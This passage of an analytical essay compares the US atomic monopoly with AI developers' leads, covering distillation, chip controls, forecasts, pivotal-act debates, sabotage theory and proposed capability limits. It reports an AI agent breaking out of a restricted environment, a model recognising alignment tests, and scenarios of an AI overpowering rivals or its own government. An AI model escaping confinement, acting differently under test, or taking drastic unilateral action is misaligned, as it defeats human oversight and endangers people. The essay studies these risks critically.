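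- The same month, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

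The accusations come from the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The advisory also carelessly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, although OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 first appeared. Any GPT-5 data could only have gone into later versions.

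Even so, distillation probably shortens the lag. It works best for catching up, because it requires a stronger model to copy. It also depends on the leader selling access to that model, which AI companies do to fund the next one. The United States never had to fund its nuclear weapons by selling its rivals the use of them.

Insiders are a danger in AI companies, as they were at Los Alamos. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. That case did not involve stolen weights. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if American companies soon train a model able to replace their best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights.

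### Chips in the place of uranium

Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the best. The United States restricts their export to China, much as it once bought up the world's known uranium and blocked sales of vacuum pumps.

In one way, chips are a better bottleneck than uranium. Soviet prospectors could search Central Asia for uranium, but very few companies can make the most advanced chips. However, smugglers can ship chips ready to use, and companies can rent them abroad. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges accusing three people of conspiring to divert AI servers to China (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Nvidia chips not approved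 for export to China were running in at least two data centres there. Nvidia also stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad.

A better method can also weaken a bottleneck. During the war, American and Soviet engineers gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Ord writes that small teams in both countries later got centrifuges to work, and that the machines proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. In AI, a better training method can produce the same model with fewer chips.

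The CIA's analysts had evidence from Bitterfeld of a large Soviet programme, but they trusted their estimate of how much uranium the Soviets had. Someone who thinks the chip shortage keeps China a year behind could make the same mistake by explaining away every good Chinese model as a copy. Some of these models may owe a lot to copying, but a copied ability to write software or find security flaws is still useful.

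The uranium shortage limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could build more than it delayed the first one. A chip shortage may work similarly. China might match an American model within months but be unable to run as many copies of its own model or as many experiments. That would be a serious handicap, but if the United States treated it as a delay, it would overestimate how long its lead would last.

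### How quickly the forecasts move

A developer planning around its lead also needs to know when the dangerous capabilities will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its estimate three times in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for their work. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

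Twelve weeks later they changed their minds. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was an outside estimate, published five days earlier, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Under the most aggressive version of their own model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance.

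They responded to new evidence much better than the CIA, which was still predicting a Soviet bomb in mid-1953 three weeks after the Soviet test. But anyone who used their forecast to make a plan in August would have had to start again in November. The new forecast could also be wrong, since it relies heavily on one report whose most informative evidence is secret.

Gordin notes that AI forecasters have to follow many developers that keep commercial secrets. He also describes how institutional interests shaped the atomic forecasts. The air force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected it later. AI companies have similar reasons to prefer some estimates. A company may want to show that China is close behind when it asks for tighter export controls, but tell investors that its lead is safe.

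### If twelve months turn out to be three

In July 1948 the CIA expected the monopoly to last about 60 more months, and it lasted about 14. A developer that counts on 12 months and is wrong by the same factor has 12 × 14 ÷ 60 = 2.8 months, or about three. That is roughly the lag Raschka measured for the best Chinese open-weight model. Other atomic forecasts would leave it more time:

| Forecast of the Soviet bomb | Months expected | Months that remained | What 12 expected months become |
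|---|---|---|---|
| Denver scientists, December 1945 (middle of their range) | 48 | 44 | 11 |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 72 | 46 | 7.7 |
| CIA, July 1948 (earliest date) | 24 | 14 | 7 |
| Groves, September 1945 (middle of his range) | 102 | 47 | 5.5 |
| CIA, July 1948 (most probable date) | 60 | 14 | 2.8 |

The CIA's earliest date would have been a much safer basis for planning than its most probable one.

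These ratios depend on when the forecaster spoke, so they are not a general rule. On 24 August 1949 the CIA still expected the monopoly to last almost four more years, but it ended five days later. By that ratio, a lead expected to last 12 months would last little more than a day. Leaders can also underestimate their lead. During the war the Americans and British feared that Germany might get the bomb first, although its programme was far behind theirs.

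Leads in other weapons have had no standard length either. By Ord's dates, the second country took four years to follow the first with the fission bomb, one to three years with the hydrogen bomb, depending on which Soviet test counts, and one year with the intercontinental missile. Even the order is debatable for the missile, since Ord lists the United States first, in 1959, but the Soviet Union had tested one in 1957. The three-month figure is therefore best used to test a plan rather than to predict how long a lead will last.

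Ord applies this kind of test to the idea of building powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it becomes generally intelligent. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak so quickly that there would be almost no time for the safety work. Some other plans, with invented durations, do better or worse:

- Six months of safety research on a finished model: this does not fit. Halfway through, the developer would have to choose between completing the research and staying ahead.
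- Two months of testing before release: this fits, but leaves only a month to fix whatever the testers find.
- Safety research, test methods and security measures completed before the model exists: these survive, because they do not use up any of the lead.
- An agreement with rivals that the developer starts to negotiate once it is ahead: this almost certainly fails. The talks on the Baruch Plan lasted more than three years and produced nothing.
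- Steps that begin when a rival reaches a certain level, whatever the date: these can survive a bad forecast if the developer is watching. The Americans noticed the Soviet test because the air force had begun regular patrols by that spring.

### Whether an AI lead could grow

The main objection to using the atomic monopoly as a guide to AI is that AI can help with AI research, whereas bombs did not help anyone design better bombs. The American stockpile grew quickly in 1948 and 1949, but its growth did not speed up American physicists or slow down Soviet ones. A developer with the best model, however, might use it to improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead.

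Some evidence now supports the first half of this argument. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

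METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The measured speed-up also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would have made its later progress look faster than it was.

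In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what doubling the overall pace would require. Cotra is a colleague of METR's investigators but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
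2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. Getting two to three times as much progress from the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so the required boost is by now perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times, which is close. Cotra thinks the process could compound very rapidly, because better models would speed up the work that produces the next ones. But the third step also counts against rapid compounding, since the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

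Even if this is right, the lead grows only if rivals do not speed up as well. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, with progress measured in months of work at the old pace. The table shows the position a year later.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap, in months of work at the old pace | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 months |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 months |
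| 2 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows fivefold in a year. If both double their pace, its lead, measured in time, is halved because the follower needs half as long to reach the leader's current level.

The public record does not yet show leads growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close their 4.4-month gap in about 11 months, though a trend fitted to so few models could easily change. Every strong open-weight model also gives other developers a research assistant only a few months behind the best.

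These comparisons would miss a lead that was growing in private. Anthropic's staff were describing help from internal models, which competitors cannot download or distil. Chips would matter more in such a race than uranium did, because AI systems doing research need them both to run and to test their ideas. A developer with more chips might therefore gain more from a model than a rival that had copied it would.

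## What the episode shows about decisive action by an AI leader

An AI developer whose lead grew quickly enough might be able to overpower all its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, and looked to the atomic monopoly for evidence of what the holder of such a lead might do. He thought the United States may have had this advantage after 1945, or could have obtained it. It could then have destroyed, or threatened to destroy, any other country's atomic programme, or used its bombs to bargain for a strong world government.

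The Harmon committee's findings suggest that the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage even in the spring of 1949, when it expected to lose most of Western Europe at the start of a war. It might have had one if it had built bombs faster. An AI developer could misjudge its position in the same way, because it can confirm that it is first much more easily than it can confirm that it is able to win.

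### The argument for acting before others catch up

The most urgent argument for using an AI lead comes from people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about this danger for more than two decades, set it out in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) His argument has four steps:

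1. Chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so other developers will soon be able to build whatever the leader has built. He supposed that five others would manage it within two years.
2. Sooner or later one of them will build a misaligned AI that destroys the world.
3. If the large developers all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.
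4. While few developers have such an AI, one of them must therefore use it to stop everybody else.

Yudkowsky calls the last step a pivotal act. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

The argument has the same structure as the case for a preventive war:

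| Premise | 1945 to 1949 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The lead will end | The Soviet Union will get the bomb | Other developers will catch up |
| Waiting is much worse | A later war, with atomic bombs on both sides | A follower builds a misaligned AI, or a hostile state gets a decisive strategic advantage |
| The leader can win now | American bombs can defeat the Soviet Union | The leader's AI can stop the others and will do as its developer intends |
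| The victory will last | The Soviet Union will stay disarmed | Nobody will make new chips and start again |

The premise that the lead will end is at least as strong for AI, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. But a short lead makes it harder to win, because the leader has to act sooner and has less time to check that its AI will do as intended. American planners faced a similar problem in that they had the fewest bombs when the most time remained before the Soviets would have one.

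Yudkowsky does not think any developer can meet the third premise. He believes that an AI weak enough to be safe would be too weak to stop other developers, and that the first mistake with a stronger one would be fatal. He uses the pivotal act mainly to test proposals for controlling AI, by asking whether they would still work on a system powerful enough to carry one out. General Anderson, by contrast, was sure he could do the job.

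### Using the lead to dominate

Others want the leader to keep its advantage and use it against hostile states. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, would give its owners "complete dominance" over those without it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also in 2024, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

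Aschenbrenner and Amodei both assumed that somebody would get this power, and that it would be intolerable for an authoritarian government to get it first. Aschenbrenner also valued a lead because a country two years ahead could use some of that time to work on safety. Amodei wanted the coalition to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it, until its adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to compete. His proposal resembles Russell's ultimatum, but it has no deadline and offers a reward for accepting.

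The atomic record is discouraging for this plan. Stalin answered American superiority by refusing concessions and building his own bomb. China might respond to an AI lead in the same way, and it can already destroy American cities, a deterrent Stalin lacked before 1949. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two levels of advantage. AI-designed cyberweapons or drones might let a state subdue its opponents in most disputes while leaving their nuclear deterrent intact. To dominate a nuclear power completely, the state would also have to neutralise that deterrent, for example by tracking every missile submarine or shooting down every missile. Until American AI could do this, an American leader would be closer to the position of Eisenhower in 1954, who faced a nuclear-armed rival, than to that of Truman in 1946.

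### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had objected to pivotal acts two months before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he agrees that an unsafe AI could cause human extinction, and that somebody will probably build one if the world lets every project continue. He denies that the first developer must therefore stop the others by force. He argues that long before the developer had an AI capable of this, it would probably have other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate everybody.

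He also argues that the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. A company with this plan has to hire people willing to attack its neighbours. Other organisations stop trusting it, and its own staff may stop trusting one another. If the company gets a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves. People who leave the company tell those competitors about the plan, and the competitors take more risks because they fear for their own safety. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he writes that other developers would hurry to "get there first" and carry out pivotal acts of their own.

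Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware by force in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to use them. He would rather change the world's direction through many actions by many institutions.

One reader replied to Critch that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People usually favour pivotal acts because they doubt that governments will listen, and the reader thought this doubt was the main point of disagreement.

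Critch's view on this point looks stronger than it did in 2022, because the US government now intervenes in the release of AI models. But no government has yet agreed to anything as drastic as stopping every dangerous project in the world.

The atomic case only partly supports his account of fear. Stalin ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, before any American official had proposed destroying the Soviet programme. The bomb itself was enough to alarm Stalin. Similarly, a company with an AI capable of a pivotal act might frighten its rivals nearly as much if it renounced such acts as if it planned one.

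### When the weaker side strikes first

In the 1940s Americans discussed whether the leader should attack the follower. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the reverse with AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and it runs as follows:

1. A state that is alone in having superintelligence threatens every other state's survival. If it controls the AI it can dominate them, and if it loses control the AI may kill everyone.
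2. Its rivals will therefore try to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They can do so fairly easily, because large data centres are hard to hide or protect.
4. Once every government understands this, none will try for a monopoly, because it will expect its rivals to disable the project.

A state could act against a rival's AI project by spying on it, secretly corrupting a training run, openly launching cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants or, at the extreme, firing missiles. A government could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be visible to satellites and open to attack. Many of its best researchers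 would also have to be Chinese nationals.

The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos in 1945, but it had no way to wreck Hanford. A modern follower could do more damage to a leader's data centres. It would also have the motive that Fearon's theory gives to a declining state, because it could not rely on the leader's promises. Such sabotage would be preventive, since the follower would strike before an attack by the leader was imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell as a precedent and write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but in public he proposed an ultimatum.

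Their theory requires the follower to know when to strike. A satellite can show the size of a data centre but not whether the model inside is a better chatbot or the start of something decisive. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an "observability problem" in a 2025 article. A follower could miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and start a war over an ordinary product. In 1964 American analysts misidentified the Chinese plant making material for a bomb, although they had been watching the programme for years.

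Governments have also been reluctant to carry out such attacks. Several considered bombing a nuclear programme and decided against it. Most peacetime attacks caused only modest delays. An AI leader that knows this history may gamble that its rivals will hold back too. Cyberattacks are easier to deny than bombing, which might make governments more willing to use them, but they cannot deter anyone if nobody recognises them as sabotage.

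### Why the reasons for racing are reasons not to race

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. A country has reason to race only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this. They follow these assumptions through three stages:

- Before the AI exists, rivals will see the project as a threat to their survival and may attack it.
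- When it arrives, its builders may lose control. The advantage can be decisive only if the AI's abilities jump suddenly, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump also leaves very little time to work out how to control the AI, and a race discourages spending that time well.
- If its builders do keep control, the few people who command the AI will have the same advantage over their own fellow citizens. A country that raced to defend democracy could lose it at home.

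Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma about espionage. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they will keep up, and the leader will gain little from racing. If they cannot steal it, they have more reason to attack. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. If the accusation is true and Katzke and Futerman are right, the copying may be making an attack less likely.

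They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one ninth, so even a poor inspection system might be good enough.

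That low threshold depends heavily on the value they give to racing alone. If it is worth w instead of 2, p has to exceed 1 ÷ (11 − w):

| Value of racing alone | Restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent |
| 6 | 20 percent |
| 9 | 50 percent |
| 10 or more | No chance is high enough |

Aschenbrenner would presumably put the value of winning alone much higher than 2, because he expects the winner to have time to make its AI safe. Katzke and Futerman give their own example, in which a state would choose to race. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. They reply that this calculation leaves out the risks of war and of a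 coup at home. Those risks would have to add more than 10 percentage points to change the decision.

They also assume that the rival is well informed and prefers mutual restraint. Stalin probably did not prefer mutual restraint, since he seems to have been determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans did. If a Chinese government thought the same way about AI, p would be very small.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify compliance. Katzke and Futerman reply in effect that a project of this size would be very hard to hide. There is some tension in the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, because spying good enough to justify sabotage should also catch many treaty violations. They partly accept this, since they expect the threat of sabotage to help governments demand inspections. Verifying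 a halt and sabotaging a project would both become harder if developers could train such an AI with far fewer chips or across many small sites.

### The limits that AI companies have proposed

By the autumn of 2026 some leading developers were themselves asking for restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who felt unable to slow down safely on their own. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on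 Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). If so, a pivotal act would be dangerous even if the developer had solved alignment, the problem Yudkowsky considers hardest.

They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In general, perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next.

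On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures but objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and so leaves out much of what makes models capable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. A limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into that stage, and they could also game the measure.

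Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how large this gap might be. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 percent of the pace of the best open-weight models. If the same is true of the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take at most about 23 months under a fixed cap. Ivanov's uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent corresponds to 16 to 34 months. He doubts that the result would transfer reliably, since developers under a cap would try harder to improve models in other ways.

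The proposal is much less complete than the Baruch Plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that broke it. Baruch had answers to the last two questions, though Stalin would not accept them.

Unlike the negotiators of 1946, the companies can begin without exposing themselves to attack. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find targets for American bombers, but competitors can learn from a loss curve only how well a company is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

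Both companies have also slowed down on their own. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei, who two years earlier had called for military superiority, now wants a speed limit on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In early December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind. Six weeks is almost half of that gap, so a company could not delay training often and stay ahead unless its competitors did the same.

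### A bomb has no aims

Truman could worry about whether a bomb would go off, whether the crew would find the target and what Stalin would do next, but the bomb had no ability to choose another target. An AI leader would be relying on a system that makes plans and acts by itself. If that system is misaligned, the developer could beat its rivals and then be defeated by its own AI.

The Manhattan Project's scientists did consider whether the bomb might destroy its makers by igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk lower. The physicists could calculate this risk because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that an advanced AI is misaligned, so developers rely largely on watching how it behaves in tests.

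Those tests are becoming less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested in 96 percent of cases. An AI with hidden aims would have good reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, though the finding does not mean that this model behaved badly or was pretending to behave well.

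Suppose a developer is 80 percent sure that its AI is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy AI always passes the tests. If an untrustworthy AI would pass 20 percent of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 95 percent. If it recognises the tests and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence to only about 82 percent. That leaves an 18 percent chance of handing a pivotal act to an AI with other aims, about 60,000 times the risk Compton would accept.

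An advocate of acting could fairly answer that a follower's AI would be no safer, which is why the second premise matters so much. Someone almost certain that a follower will destroy the world should accept a large risk to prevent it, just as someone certain of war in 1948 had reason to strike first. But the followers' AI does not exist yet, so there may still be time to change how they build it.

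### A company is not a government

An AI company that attacked its competitors would be acting more like Anderson, who lost his post for publicly offering to use American bombs, than like Truman, who had legal authority over them.

The US government has already shown it can overrule a leading developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July, and a delay of that length, 19 days, would use up much of a lead measured in weeks or months.

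A company planning a pivotal act would have to keep it secret from officials or win their support. If officials supported it, it would become an act of the American state, and China would probably treat the destruction of its chips as an attack by the United States. Without their support, the company would need an AI strong enough to defy its own government as well as its competitors. The events of June do not show that officials could prevent a pivotal act, because an order to withdraw a model from customers might not stop a company from using it internally.

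Using atomic bombs also required many people to cooperate, from the teams that assembled them to the crews that would have flown them to their targets. Any of these people could have refused an order they thought was illegal. A few people in charge of a powerful AI might not need anyone else's consent, which is why Katzke and Futerman want such a system to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. But such an AI could also refuse a proper order by mistake, so its judgement would have to be very reliable.

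### An attack that need not kill

Preventive war in the 1940s meant burning cities, and the moral objection to that probably did much to restrain Truman. An AI leader might be able to stop its rivals without killing anybody. Critch lists hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, and using tiny robots to find and wreck AI hardware without directly harming people.

This would remove one of the strongest objections to acting first. If Groves could have disabled the Soviet reactor in the Urals remotely, without hurting its workers, Truman would have found it much harder to refuse. A developer that believes it can save the world by breaking some machines may feel obliged to do it.

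The attack could still lead to deaths. Hospitals and power grids may depend on the same data centres, and a nuclear-armed government whose computers were failing could not rule out that its missiles would be next. *NSC 68*'s objections about foreign opinion and the order after victory would also still apply, because they did not depend on the number of dead.

The victory also might not last, and an American strike on the Soviet Union would have had the same problem. If an AI leader destroyed its rivals' chips, their engineers would still be alive and have good reason to start again. The leader would then have to watch every factory in the world that could make advanced chips, and be ready to attack again.
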